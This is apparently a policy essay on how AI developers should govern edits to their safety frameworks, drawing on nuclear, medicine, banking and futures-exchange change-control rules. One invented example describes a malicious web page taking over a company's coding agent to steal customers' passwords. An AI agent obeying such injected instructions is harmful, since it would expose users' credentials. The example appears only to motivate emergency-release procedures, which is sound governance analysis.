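A published list saves staff from arguing about whether each routine edit is important. It also gives outsiders something specific to check, because most items come with conditions. For example, deleting a duplicate is harmless only if the remaining copy is equally binding. If Anthropic deleted the summary of a roadmap goal from its policy as a duplicate, the goal would remain only in the roadmap, which is easier to change.

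Two of the NRC's items, "clarifications" and reorganisation, don't suit AI frameworks. As we saw in the changelogs of Anthropic and OpenAI, calling an edit a clarification isn't good evidence that it's harmless. And the managers who want to move a testing team shouldn't be the only people who judge whether it would still be independent afterwards. A developer could leave both items off its list and put such edits through the eight screening questions, which most clarifications would still pass easily.

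### Direction or size

The three programme rules depend on the direction of a change, so any reduction in commitments or effectiveness needs approval, however small. Section 50.59 first uses direction to decide whether a change needs a full evaluation. For four of the eight criteria, it then uses size to decide whether the change needs a licence amendment.

The NRC adopted the size test after long experience with a stricter one. Before 1999, a change needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction "may be increased". Read literally, this covered even a tiny possible increase. The new wording gave operators limited flexibility, which they could use because they already had accident analyses to measure a change against.

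AI frameworks should start with whether a change strengthens or weakens a safeguard, because developers have no agreed way to measure the size of most changes. Letting one employee instead of two authorise each copy of a model clearly weakens a safeguard. Whether the effect is more than minimal depends on how likely an employee is to steal the model and how often the second person would have stopped the theft, and nobody has reliable figures for either. Under a test based on size, the developer could sincerely answer that the increase in risk was minimal, which would bring back the problem with "material" changes.

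A test based only on a change's direction will also catch trivial edits. Extending a reporting deadline from 30 days to 31 is a reduction, but it shouldn't need board approval. The developer could set small allowances in advance for provisions that contain numbers, such as up to three extra days on a reporting deadline. Each allowance would cover the total change since the last approval, so that ten three-day extensions couldn't turn 30 days into 60 without approval.

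### The NRC's 2026 proposals

On 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed giving quantitative risk results a larger role in section 50.59. The proposal is part of a broad revision of its reactor rules in response to a presidential order of May 2025. Under the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, operators could use these results to show that a change doesn't more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident or the likelihood of a malfunction. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the results would include the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core. They would supplement, not replace, the existing safety analysis.

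The other change to section 50.59 may be more useful to AI developers. An operator could alter its methods of analysis without case-by-case approval if the NRC had approved its programme for checking that its models were valid and measuring their uncertainty. The operator would then apply that programme to each new model. Similarly, an outside body could approve a developer's procedure for validating evaluations, and the developer could then replace individual tests as needed without the board approving each one. This would work only if the outside body understood the procedure and sometimes checked how the developer used it.

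The proposal doesn't appear to have become law yet. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC completed a different rule on 22 October and described it as the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. In its August public meeting slides, also titled *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the commission estimated that the final version of the July proposal would come out in December. It also invited comments on whether the risk-based approach works for plants with digital systems.

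Other proposals could affect the rules on programmes and records. The July package would make emergency plans easier to change and offer some applicants an alternative set of quality assurance criteria. In June, the NRC (2026) proposed replacing prescriptive security requirements with performance-based ones. In September, it proposed reducing routine reporting and recordkeeping, among other changes, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The deadlines and tests described above could change soon, so anyone who copies them should check the current text first.

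### What an AI developer lacks

When a nuclear operator checks whether a change reduces its commitments, it compares the new text with commitments that the NRC has accepted. An AI developer would compare its new framework with an old one that it wrote itself. A test for reductions would then protect a weak framework just as much as a strong one, and a company that had promised more would have to seek approval more often than a rival that had promised little, which could discourage ambitious promises. An outside review of the whole framework before the test took effect would help, because later changes would then be compared with an approved version.

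A nuclear operator also needs a licence. The NRC can refuse to amend it, and its inspectors can examine the operator's reasons for not requesting an amendment. None of the AI rules discussed above gives an outside body similar power over changes to a framework. A developer could give an outside body part of that power by contract or in its corporate rules, but it would then need to prevent itself from cancelling the arrangement. Question 8, on changes to the rules for revision, is meant to identify attempts to cancel it.

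Finally, nuclear operators can calculate doses for a defined set of accidents and compare them with legal limits. Most AI thresholds describe abilities in words, and developers can't yet say precisely how much an edit would change the probability of a catastrophe. Even within the nuclear industry, the criteria depend on how the operator made its original safety case. NEI wrote a separate set, based on section 50.59, for reactors whose licences rest on a newer, more quantitative method. AI developers would need criteria that fit their own evidence, which for now lets them judge whether a change reduces a safeguard better than how much it increases the risk.

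## Set notice periods, an urgent route and a periodic log

A nuclear operator usually either waits for approval or makes a change and reports it later. For some changes, regulators of medicines, bank models and futures exchanges also let a company give notice, wait for a fixed period and go ahead unless the regulator stops it. The advance notice path for AI frameworks copies this procedure. How well it works depends on what the regulator can do during the wait and how much the company has to disclose.

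### Waiting times in medicine, banking and futures trading

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts changes to an approved medicine by how much they could damage its quality. eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application) gives the text of the rule, 21 CFR 314.70, as of August 2026. A company needs approval before it sells a medicine made with a change that has "substantial potential" for an adverse effect, such as a new sterilisation method. If the potential is moderate, the company sends the FDA a full explanation and may start selling 30 days after the agency receives it. For some of these changes, such as extra quality checks, it may start as soon as the FDA has the notice. The company reports changes with minimal potential for harm, such as replacing a machine with another of the same design, once a year.

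The EU has a similar scale for changes to medicines. Under *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1234/2008*, a company can make a "type IA" change, which has little or no impact on quality, safety or efficacy, and report it within 12 months in an annual update. It must report a few type IA changes immediately after making them. For a type IB change, the company must notify the regulator first and wait up to 30 days for an answer. A type II change may have a significant impact and needs approval, normally after a 60-day assessment. The regulation's latest revision has applied since January 2025. New guidelines on classifying changes have applied since 15 January 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guidance on the application of the revised variations framework*.

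The EU sets numerical thresholds for changes to banks' risk models. Many banks use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and the results help determine how much capital a bank must hold. A bank therefore gains from a change that makes its loans look safer. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) measures changes by their effect on risk-weighted exposures, which are roughly the bank's loans adjusted for risk. A bank needs permission for a change that lowers its total by at least 1.5%, or the part the model covers by at least 15%. It must give two months' notice of a change that lowers the part the model covers by at least 5%. Some kinds of change need permission or notice whatever their size, and the bank reports the rest afterwards, at least once a year.

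Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted exposures, and one model covers €4 billion of them. The bank must give notice of a change to the model that cuts the €4 billion by €200 million, and it needs permission for a cut of €600 million. If the model covered €40 billion instead, the bank would need permission for a cut of €1.5 billion, which is less than 4% of the model's exposures but 1.5% of the bank's total. The two limits cover both a large change to a small model and a modest change to a large one. Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1311* (2025) reports that separate rules for market risk models took effect in November 2025.

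The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical standards for bank supervision, has proposed requiring permission for fewer changes. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) explains that the number of permission requests had strained supervisors and left them less time to investigate their own concerns, while banks waited longer to improve their models, even to correct known defects. The draft keeps the limits of 1.5%, 5% and 15%. But for many changes, such as adding or removing a factor that a model uses to rate borrowers, banks would only have to give notice unless the change breaches a numerical limit or fundamentally alters the ratings. Council of the EU's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026) records that the EBA sent the draft to the European Commission on 30 March. The Commission doesn't appear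 to have adopted it yet, so the 2014 regulation, as amended in 2015, still applies.

The EBA's account is better evidence than anything in the AI changelogs that requiring too many approvals does harm, although its assessment is mostly qualitative. It also shows that requiring too many approvals can reduce safety, since some of the delayed changes were repairs.

American futures exchanges can change most of their rules in either of two ways. Under eCFR's *Voluntary submission of rules for Commission review and approval*, an exchange may ask the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for approval. The regulator has 45 days to review the request and can extend this by up to 45 more. Under eCFR's *Self-certification of rules*, the exchange certifies that the new rule complies with the law and puts it into effect after ten business days. The exchange can make some routine changes, such as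 correcting typing errors, at once and report them in a weekly notice. Changes to matters such as holidays and dress codes need no notice, but the exchange must keep a record of them. This last group explicitly excludes voting requirements, decision-making procedures and rules on conflicts of interest. An AI developer should likewise never treat a change to who decides as routine.

### What the overseer can do during the wait

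Each regulator has some power to stop a change during the notice period. The table also includes clearing houses whose failure could threaten the financial system. A separate CFTC rule, also on eCFR, covers these clearing houses.

| Notice procedure | Wait | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| US medicines, moderate change | 30 days from receipt | Demand missing information, or require prior approval |
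| EU medicines, type IB | 30 days from acknowledging a valid notice | Refuse with reasons |
| EU bank models | Two months | Reclassify the change as one that needs permission, or question whether it complies with the rules |
| US futures exchanges, self-certified rule | Ten business days | Suspend the rule for 90 days, and object if it conflicts with the law |
| US clearing houses, change affecting risk | 60 days from the notice or from the last information requested | Object, or take 60 more days over a novel or complex change |

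The FDA can require approval for a change without showing that the change is dangerous. If it tells the company within 30 days that the change belongs in the category that needs approval, the company must wait for that approval. The CFTC's power to suspend an exchange's rule is weaker. It can suspend a rule for 90 days if the rule raises novel or complex issues, has an inadequate explanation or may conflict with the law, and it must take public comments for 30 of those days. When the 90 days end, the rule takes effect without the CFTC's agreement unless the CFTC has objected that it is inconsistent with the law.

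An overseer of an AI framework needs both powers. If the overseer can't tell what an edit does, it should be able to extend the notice period once and ask questions. If it thinks the developer answered a screening question wrongly, it should be able to move the edit to an approval path, where the edit can't take effect without explicit approval. To do so, the overseer should have to name the question and give a reason in a sentence or two, such as "I think the answer to question 3 is yes because these tests would now finish after release." Without that requirement, a cautious overseer could send every edit to the approval path and recreate the backlog that EBA describes.

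EU medicines law also provides for changes that fit no category. The company treats such a change as type IB by default, but the regulator can move it up to type II if it concludes, on checking the notice, that the impact may be significant. A company that is unsure can ask in advance for a recommendation, which it gets within 60 days. The regulators publish these recommendations, with commercial secrets removed, and add new classifications to the guidelines. An AI overseer should also publish its rulings, so that developers with similar edits don't have to argue the same point again.

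### How long the notice period should be

A 30-day notice period seems a reasonable starting point for AI frameworks, with one possible 30-day extension. The CFTC manages with ten business days, but it has permanent staff who review filings. The overseer of an AI framework might be a few part-time directors or a small outside body, and independent researchers also need time to read the edit and write to the overseer.

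With a 30-day notice period, a developer that revises often could announce one set of edits before the previous set took effect. This would sometimes have happened to Anthropic, whose versions 3.0 to 3.4 came between 27 and 43 days apart. The overlap is manageable if each edit has its own effective date, and edits that can go in the log wouldn't have to wait.

The period should start only when the notice is complete, and it should pause while the overseer waits for an answer. The EU does this for type II changes. If the developer amends the edit, the period should start again. Otherwise a developer could publish a mild edit, replace it with a stronger one on day 29 and leave everyone a day to read it. The period also starts again when an exchange makes an amendment, unless the regulator asked for it or the exchange is only correcting something like a typing error.

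### What the notice should contain

A notice that only announces a change gives the overseer nothing to check. The FDA asks for the same core information in a 30-day notice as in an application for approval, including the company's studies of the change and the data from them. This lets the agency judge whether the company chose the right category. If the agency moves the change to a stricter category, it already has most of what it needs for a full review.

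Exchanges must mark every addition and deletion in the text and explain the rule's operation, purpose and effect. They must also describe any substantive opposing views from board members, exchange members or traders that they did not adopt, or state that nobody expressed any. Reporting opposing views would be particularly useful for AI frameworks, because an engineer who argued against an edit can probably spot omissions in the developer's explanation that an overseer could easily miss. The developer could report the objection without naming the engineer.

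The EBA's draft would require banks to explain why they are changing a model, including whether the change corrects a defect and, if so, whether the bank's own reviewers or its supervisor found it. Someone independent within the bank would also have to review the category chosen for the change. A developer could add the same check by having someone other than the edit's author answer the eight screening questions.

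An AI notice should therefore include the old and new wording, the planned date, the reason for the edit, the screening answers and any unresolved objections. It should also list the models that the company would treat differently under the new text. In the earlier example, where "before release" becomes "before public release", the list would immediately show the overseer if a model that staff are about to start using would no longer need tests first.

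Some of this information could help a thief or reveal an unannounced product. Exchanges can omit confidential material from the copy on their websites while giving the CFTC the whole filing, and an AI developer could do the same. The public copy should still show that something is missing and roughly what it concerns.

### When silence can count as approval

Under several of these rules, silence counts as approval, but not for the most serious changes to medicines. A type IB change counts as accepted if the regulator hasn't refused it within 30 days. For a type II change, the company must wait for the regulator to approve it. Where several countries have authorised the same medicine, one of them assesses the change, and the others count as agreeing if they don't object within 30 days. Relying on silence is much less risky in that case because one regulator has already examined the evidence.

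The FDA's 30-day procedure does not treat silence as approval. After 30 days, the company may start selling medicines made with the change while its application is still pending. If the FDA later rejects the change, it can order the company to stop distributing those medicines, so the company bears the risk of acting early.

The CFTC accepts deemed approval even when an exchange has asked for approval, but only if the filing is complete. The CFTC must approve any rule that is consistent with the law, whether or not it thinks the rule is a good idea, so less depends on its judgement than it would for an edit to an AI safeguard.

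These examples suggest that treating silence as approval is safe when a late objection can still undo most of the harm, or when someone competent has already reviewed the change. An edit that moves a reporting deadline by a week probably meets the first condition, but one that lets a company release a model with fewer safeguards doesn't, because restoring the old text won't undo what users have already done with the model. Edits on the two approval paths should therefore wait for an actual answer. A slow reviewer could then hold up a developer, so each reviewer should have a deadline and a named substitute who takes over if the reviewer misses it.

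Edits on the advance notice path can take effect if the overseer doesn't respond. The developer should then record "no response", not "approved", and the overseer should remain free to move the edit to a stricter path later. The EU's 30-day period for a type IB change starts when the regulator acknowledges a valid notice, so the regulator has at least looked at it. An AI overseer should acknowledge notices too. If notices regularly go unacknowledged, the board has a staffing problem, which it should fix before allowing more edits on this path.

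### Tighten a safeguard first and file the notice later

A company shouldn't have to wait 30 days to make something safer. A drug company that learns of a new danger from a medicine it sells in the United States can add or strengthen a warning on the label and distribute the new label as soon as the FDA receives its application. It can also delete a false claim that the medicine works. The company needs new information, and its evidence that the medicine causes the problem must meet the FDA's normal standard for warnings. The FDA reviews the change afterwards.

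The EU has a faster procedure for an "urgent safety restriction", an interim change in response to new information about safe use. The company tells the regulators immediately, and the restriction counts as accepted if they don't object within 24 hours. The company must apply for the corresponding permanent change within 15 days of starting the restriction. Regulators can also impose a restriction themselves.

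OpenAI tightened first in August 2026, when it decided to monitor Astra more closely before it had rewritten its framework. But none of the developers' amendment rules described above sets out an urgent route, so the next two examples are invented.

Suppose a company lets vetted biologists use a model without its usual filters, and its framework requires one identity check per account. On Monday morning, the company discovers that a customer has sold access to an account. The answer to all eight screening questions is no, so the company can tighten the check at once, and by Monday evening it is checking identity at every login. By Tuesday evening, it tells the overseer what happened, what it changed and when. Within 15 days, it publishes the new wording with a full notice, leaving out details that would help someone evade the check.

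The overseer might still object, because checks at every login could lock out researchers who are working on an outbreak, and a narrower measure might work just as well. A tightening can also weaken something else, for example if the staff who run the new checks used to watch for theft of the model. The answer to question 2 would then be yes for the transfer of staff, so the transfer would need the normal procedure even though the identity check didn't. If the company used the incident to let its product team decide who gets an account, that edit would also need the normal procedure, because it moves decision authority.

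If a company tightens its framework after an incident, it also shouldn't log the change as a routine edit. EU medicines law treats stricter quality limits as a type IA change, but not if they result from unexpected events during manufacture. The stricter limit may be welcome, but the regulator needs to know what went wrong in case the problem is larger than the company thinks. In the biology example, the overseer would want to know whether other customers had sold access too.

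### Relax a rule only with approval

Sometimes a safety rule delays a repair. Suppose a framework requires ten days of dangerous-capability tests before any new version of a model reaches customers. Attackers then find that a malicious web page can take over the company's coding agent and steal customers' passwords. Engineers fix the flaw in a day by retraining the model, but the repaired model is a new version, so customers would have to keep using the flawed one for ten more days.

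The company should first look for a repair that doesn't relax the rule, such as switching the agent off or blocking its access to the web. Either would count as a tightening. But if hospitals were using the agent to keep their computer systems running, switching it off suddenly could also do serious harm, and some hospitals might need the web access. The company should ask to release the repaired version early only in a case like this.

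Existing emergency rules offer two models for such a request. If filing first isn't practicable, a futures exchange's governing board can put an emergency rule into effect and file it within the next 24 hours. The CFTC can then review or suspend it. The procedure is the same whether the emergency rule is stricter or looser than the old one.

The EU is more cautious about vaccines. In a public health emergency, regulators may temporarily accept a change to a vaccine against the pathogen causing it, even if some of the usual data are missing. The European Commission, not the manufacturer, decides whether there is an emergency. The vaccine's benefits must still outweigh its risks, and the manufacturer must supply the missing data by a deadline.

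AI developers should follow the vaccine rule when they relax a safeguard. The exchange rule is workable partly because the CFTC can suspend a bad rule soon afterwards, but a developer that releases a dangerous model may not be able to undo the damage. The developer also often has a commercial reason to treat a missed launch date as an emergency. The urgent route should therefore speed up approval without removing the need for it. Similarly, the FDA lets companies request expedited review for public health reasons or because delay would cause them extraordinary hardship, but they still need its approval.

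For the coding agent, the company would send its request to whoever normally has to approve such an edit. Each approving body would need a deputy on call who could answer within 24 hours, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The request might propose releasing the repaired model only to existing customers after a two-day test of the most severe risks, while other tests continued. If the model failed any of the remaining tests, the company would withdraw it.

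The approver should check that serious harm is already happening or is likely to happen before the normal procedure could finish, and that relaxing the rule would reduce it. A rival's launch wouldn't qualify for the urgent route. The route should also never cover publishing a model's weights, since the company couldn't withdraw them if a later test went badly.

### Expiry dates and later ratification

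An emergency relaxation should end automatically. In the example, 14 days would leave time for the full set of tests, with a short margin. The permission should name the model, the rule and the date, so nobody can use it for the next release. If the company needs longer, it should apply through the normal procedure.

An emergency tightening should have the opposite default and stay in force until somebody decides to remove it. Otherwise, a safeguard could lapse because nobody renewed it in time. But developers might hesitate to tighten anything if going back to the old rule always required approval, so until the overseer or board ratifies the new safeguard, a developer should be able to return to the last approved text by telling the overseer why. After ratification, removing the safeguard would be a reduction and would go through the screening questions like any other edit.

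The board should review each use of the urgent route within about 30 days. If the change tightened the framework, the board would decide whether to make the new wording permanent. If it relaxed the framework, the board would check whether the emergency was real, whether the company stayed within what was permitted and whether the missing test results arrived. Any outside body that approved the relaxation should see the same evidence.

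Ratification shouldn't excuse a relaxation that nobody approved beforehand. If a developer broke the rule and the board later thought that was right, the public record should include both facts. The number of emergencies also matters, because a company that relaxes the same ten-day rule three times in a year probably has a bad rule and should openly propose a better one.

### What to record in the periodic log

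A company's annual report to the FDA must fully describe each minor change, give its date, include data from any tests of its effects, and state that the company has assessed those effects. EU companies must also explain how a change relates to others that led to it or follow from it. This matters for AI frameworks because a harmless-looking edit in one document may depend on a larger change in another, as with Anthropic's policy and its roadmap.

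An entry for a small, invented edit might look like this.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Document | Safety framework, section on incident reports |
| Old and new wording | "Within 30 days" becomes "within 32 days". |
| Effective date | 3 March |
| Reason | Staff need two more days to check figures from overseas offices. |
| Screening answers | Question 6: yes, but within the agreed allowance of three days. All others: no, because only the deadline changes. |
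| Change since last approval | Two of the three days used |
| Author and checker | The policy team wrote the edit, and internal audit checked the answers. |
| Related edits | The same deadline in the staff handbook |

The entry is short, but it lets readers disagree with a specific answer. Entries for edits on the agreed list of safe changes could be even shorter, naming the category instead of the screening answers. The log should also include edits from the other paths once they take effect, with a link to the notice or approval, so readers can find every change in one place. Emergency relaxations should appear with their expiry dates.

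Annual reporting would be too slow. At the pace Anthropic has recently revised its framework, a misclassified edit could stay in force through several versions before anyone outside noticed it. A weekly log, like the one exchanges send the CFTC, would limit that delay to about seven days. It would also fall well within California's 30-day deadline for material changes and come close to the five business days in the EU Code of Practice. The log should take little extra work, because the developer has already answered the screening questions and, like an exchange, could skip weeks without changes.

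When a log has gaps, readers can't tell whether nothing changed or somebody forgot to make an entry. A named executive should therefore confirm every quarter that the log is complete. The overseer should also compare the current documents with those from three months earlier and check a sample of the screening answers. If the overseer finds an edit that should have gone through a different procedure, the developer should restore the old wording while the edit goes through the right one. Likewise, under EU medicines law, a company must immediately stop applying a type IA change if the regulator rejects it.

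## Assign each finding to a path

After someone screens an edit, the developer needs a rule that uses the answers to assign the edit to an approval path. Anthropic has something close to this for risk reports, where findings made while preparing a report can change who must approve or review it.

### Findings that already change who reviews a report

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's experts draft a risk report and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust what they decided. But the board and the Trust must both approve the report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk other developers' AI already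 poses.

If Anthropic judges that the risk from the whole industry is high and relies even partly on the comparison with rivals, its report must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Heavy reliance on the comparison also requires more signatures. The extra scrutiny makes sense because a company with reckless enough rivals could use this argument to justify almost any release.

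Anthropic must get an external review if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The reviewer receives the report, with almost nothing removed, within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewer can criticise the report but can't block it. The Trust can also request an external review when neither condition holds.

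No single official can prevent a finding that the redactions are significant. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it is, and that condition became hard to apply in November 2026. As Zinner points out, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think this model met the threshold, though it wasn't certain. The card is dated a day before the filing in which the company declared the threshold met. The policy doesn't settle whether a redacted report on the company's models needs an external review if the company has met the threshold but none of those models has.

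METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the relevant section of the August report and came out five days before the filing. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought they might already have crossed the threshold. The next disputed finding may not have an outside review, so a procedure for edits needs a rule for doubtful answers as well as a path for each clear one.

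### Four tests for choosing a path

The paths proposed here depend on four tests. One is how severe the harm would be if the edit were a mistake, judged by the worst plausible outcome because reliable probabilities aren't available.

Another consideration is whether the company could undo the edit before the harm occurred. That depends on how soon the company would act on the new text and whether it could reverse that action.

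The procedure should also be stricter if outsiders couldn't notice the mistake without the company's data or permission. Outsiders are good at spotting changed words. Zinner compared three versions of a paragraph in Anthropic's prospectus and noticed that the latest had dropped a sentence saying the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. But the consequences of a change are much harder to see. METR had extensive access to the company when it wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed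 nothing.

The last test is whether the company would gain commercially from the change, though a gain doesn't mean the motive is bad. Anthropic doubled the interval between its evaluations after finishing one round three days late. The change may well have improved the evaluations, but it also made the deadline easier to meet. An approver who shares in the gain will find it hard to judge whether the company's reason for a change is good or just convenient.

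Severity and reversibility mainly determine whether an edit has to wait for approval. Visibility and commercial gain mainly determine how independent the approver should be.

| Could a mistake lead to severe harm before anyone undid it? | Outsiders can't notice, and the company gains | Only one of these is true | Neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, directly | Outside approval | Board approval | Board approval |
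| Only if somebody then makes another mistake | Board approval | Board approval | Advance notice |
| No | Advance notice | Advance notice | Periodic log |

An edit that lets one employee, instead of two, authorise each copy of a model belongs on the outside approval path. A thief could take the model before anyone restored the old rule, outsiders can't watch the copying, and the company saves staff time from the change. An edit that changes who judges test results is less direct, because it does harm only if the new judge gets a result wrong, so board approval is enough in most cases.

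A developer should use the four tests to set the paths in advance, not to assess each edit. Otherwise, the author of every edit would have to say how severe its consequences could be, and the argument about what is "material" would start again.

### The proposed table

The defaults in this table are proposals, and a developer could reasonably choose others. An edit with eight "no" answers goes in the periodic log. If an edit meets one condition for moving up and another for moving down, it moves up.

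| Does the edit... | Path for "yes" | Moves up if... | Moves down if... | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. raise or narrow a danger threshold? | Outside approval | Already the highest path | An agreed outside body has approved the new threshold for the same risk: board approval | A dangerous model could go out without safeguards, and outsiders can't see how close it is to the threshold. |
| 2. reduce a required safeguard? | Outside approval | Already the highest path | A replacement does the same job, and tests show it works at least as well: board approval | Theft and misuse may be irreversible, and safeguards cost money. |
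| 3. make tests rarer, later or weaker? | Board approval | A model could go into use before its tests finish: outside approval | The old and new tests, run on the same model, show that the new one is at least as cautious: advance notice | Harm follows only if the tests miss something, but the company saves time. |
| 4. move decision authority or reduce independence? | Board approval | Management takes power from a body that oversees it, or the new decision-maker is responsible for sales or launch dates: outside approval | The power goes to somebody more independent: advance notice | Harm follows only if the new decision-maker gets something wrong, but outsiders rarely see individual decisions. |
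| 5. shrink the models, risks or activities covered? | Outside approval | Already the highest path | An equally binding public document already covers what the edit removes: board approval | Every safeguard in the framework may stop applying to whatever the edit removes. |
| 6. reduce what staff or outsiders see? | Advance notice | A reasonable outside researcher could no longer judge a safety conclusion: board approval | The detail would help an attacker, and the overseer still receives it: periodic log | The company can still publish the information later, and readers can object during the notice period. |
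| 7. turn a duty into an aim or add an exception? | Board approval | The duty is to stop, delay or restrict a model: outside approval | The duty is purely administrative, such as holding a monthly meeting: advance notice | Nothing changes until the company uses its new freedom, but it will be most tempted to when the duty is expensive. |
| 8. change the rules for revising the framework? | Outside approval | Already the highest path | Never | The edit could weaken the check on every later edit. |

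Thresholds get the strictest treatment partly because you can't tell what effect a new one has just by reading it. In version 3.3, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". The threshold now depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Only someone with the company's test results can tell which models the change leaves out.

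A section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the policy since the previous report under five headings, two about thresholds and the others about coverage dates, redactions and governance. All of these changes needed the board's approval, whatever their importance. Under the table's rules, the threshold edits would also need an outside signature, unless an agreed outside body had already approved the new wording. The new duty to disclose each redaction would need only a log entry.

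Weakening a test needs less approval than raising a threshold, even though either could let a dangerous model through. This is because outsiders can run their own tests on a public model and may find what the company missed. They can't do this with a model that only employees use, and a discovery after release may come too late. Weakening a test therefore needs more approval if a model could go into use before its tests finish.

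Outsiders find it harder to assess the removal of a whole category of risk. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, which had been under assessment but were not a formal category. Anthropic did not explain the removals in the new policy. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may no longer have expected these risks to be catastrophic, and it could have been right. An outside approver would at least have learned the reason before the change.

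Advance notice is a fairly lenient default for edits that reduce what people see. Version 3.4 let Anthropic share fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all regular-clearance staff as it had before. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. With advance notice, employees could have objected before they lost access. By the table's criteria, the edit probably wouldn't have needed board approval, because hundreds of people could still check the full report.

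The row on duties is the most contestable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that language but, according to Williams and Freund, lowered none of the safeguards already in place. An edit like this should need outside approval, not just the board's, even though nothing dangerous happens on the day it takes effect. A promise to pause matters only when pausing is expensive, and it is worth little if the company can withdraw it on its own just before then.

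### The highest path wins

A single edit can get several "yes" answers. If a framework stops applying to models that only employees use, it covers fewer models (question 5), the company may test those models less (question 3), and outsiders will probably learn less about them (question 6). These answers lead to outside approval, board approval and advance notice, respectively. The edit should take the strictest path, outside approval. Averaging the answers would be a mistake, because the loss of safeguards is just as serious when the edit does not affect the company's decision-makers.

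Only that edit waits. The rest of the revision can go ahead unless it depends on it.

Under this rule, one "yes" could delay an edit for weeks, so staff who know this will look harder for a "no". Williams and Freund describe the same difficulty with Anthropic's old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

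A milder rule would reduce the temptation, but it would let more serious edits through. It's better for someone other than the author to answer the questions and publish a reason for each "no", which the overseer can reject. Some pressure will remain, because the checker works for the same company and may want the same launch to go well.

The highest path can also be too low when one edit changes the effect of another. Suppose one edit defines a "minor update" to a model, and another exempts minor updates from testing. The definition gets eight "no" answers when screened alone and could go straight into the log. But a broad definition would exempt many more updates from testing, and an approver who saw only the exemption might not notice. The checker should screen linked edits together as well as separately. If the combination gets a "yes", every edit in it takes the higher path.

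### "Unclear" counts as "yes" until somebody resolves it

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy contains an example of an unclear answer. In version 3.0, the threshold for automated AI research referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the rate of progress.

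The two readings can be far apart. In an example that Anthropic now gives in a footnote, a year of normal progress consists of three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient. Together they make

3 × 3 = 9 times

the "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 times. Now suppose that researchers become twice as productive, that this doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, and that the supply of computing power grows as before. The year's total is then

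3 × (3 × 3) = 27 times.

Even this is generous, because Anthropic notes that doubling inputs doesn't necessarily double progress. A company could therefore cross the threshold on the productivity reading while still far below it on the other reading. Version 3.1 raised the threshold for readers who had understood the old text to be about productivity, but for Anthropic it only restated what the company had meant. The answer to question 1 is therefore "unclear", so the edit would need outside approval under the proposed rule.

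Nuclear regulation treats doubt the same way. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.1565 Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information* requires an analysis showing that a change won't make the emergency plan less effective before an operator can make it without approval. An operator that isn't sure can't produce that analysis, so it has to ask for approval.

This rule keeps anyone from gaining by vague drafting, but it burdens the wrong people. A careful drafter who admits that a sentence has two meanings faces a delay, while a careless or dishonest one can write "no" and avoid it. The drafter may not have caused the ambiguity. Anthropic was repairing a sentence that readers had complained about, and it did so within six weeks. If fixing unclear text causes a delay and leaving it alone doesn't, frameworks will stay unclear.

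Part of the answer is to let an edit take effect at once if its author adopts the stricter reading, since nobody can then say that it weakens the framework. Anthropic could have chosen the productivity reading this way. If it thought that reading would trigger the threshold too early, it could have asked for approval to use the looser one, and the approver would have known what was at stake. The burden then falls mainly on companies that want the looser reading. This doesn't work when each reading is stricter for a different model, and some honest drafters will still have to wait.

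One more sentence is often enough to resolve an "unclear" finding. Anthropic had a roadmap goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. It completed the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, and removed it from the roadmap 13 days later. The removal may drop a safeguard if the goal was a standard to maintain rather than a one-off. If Anthropic had added "We will maintain this level", the answer to whether the removal drops a safeguard would change from "unclear" to "no".

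The checker, not the author, should decide when an answer is no longer unclear, and should publish the reason. Someone who bluffs might still get a false "no" past the checker, but if the overseer later had the old wording restored, bluffing could take longer than answering honestly.

### Improvements elsewhere don't lower the path

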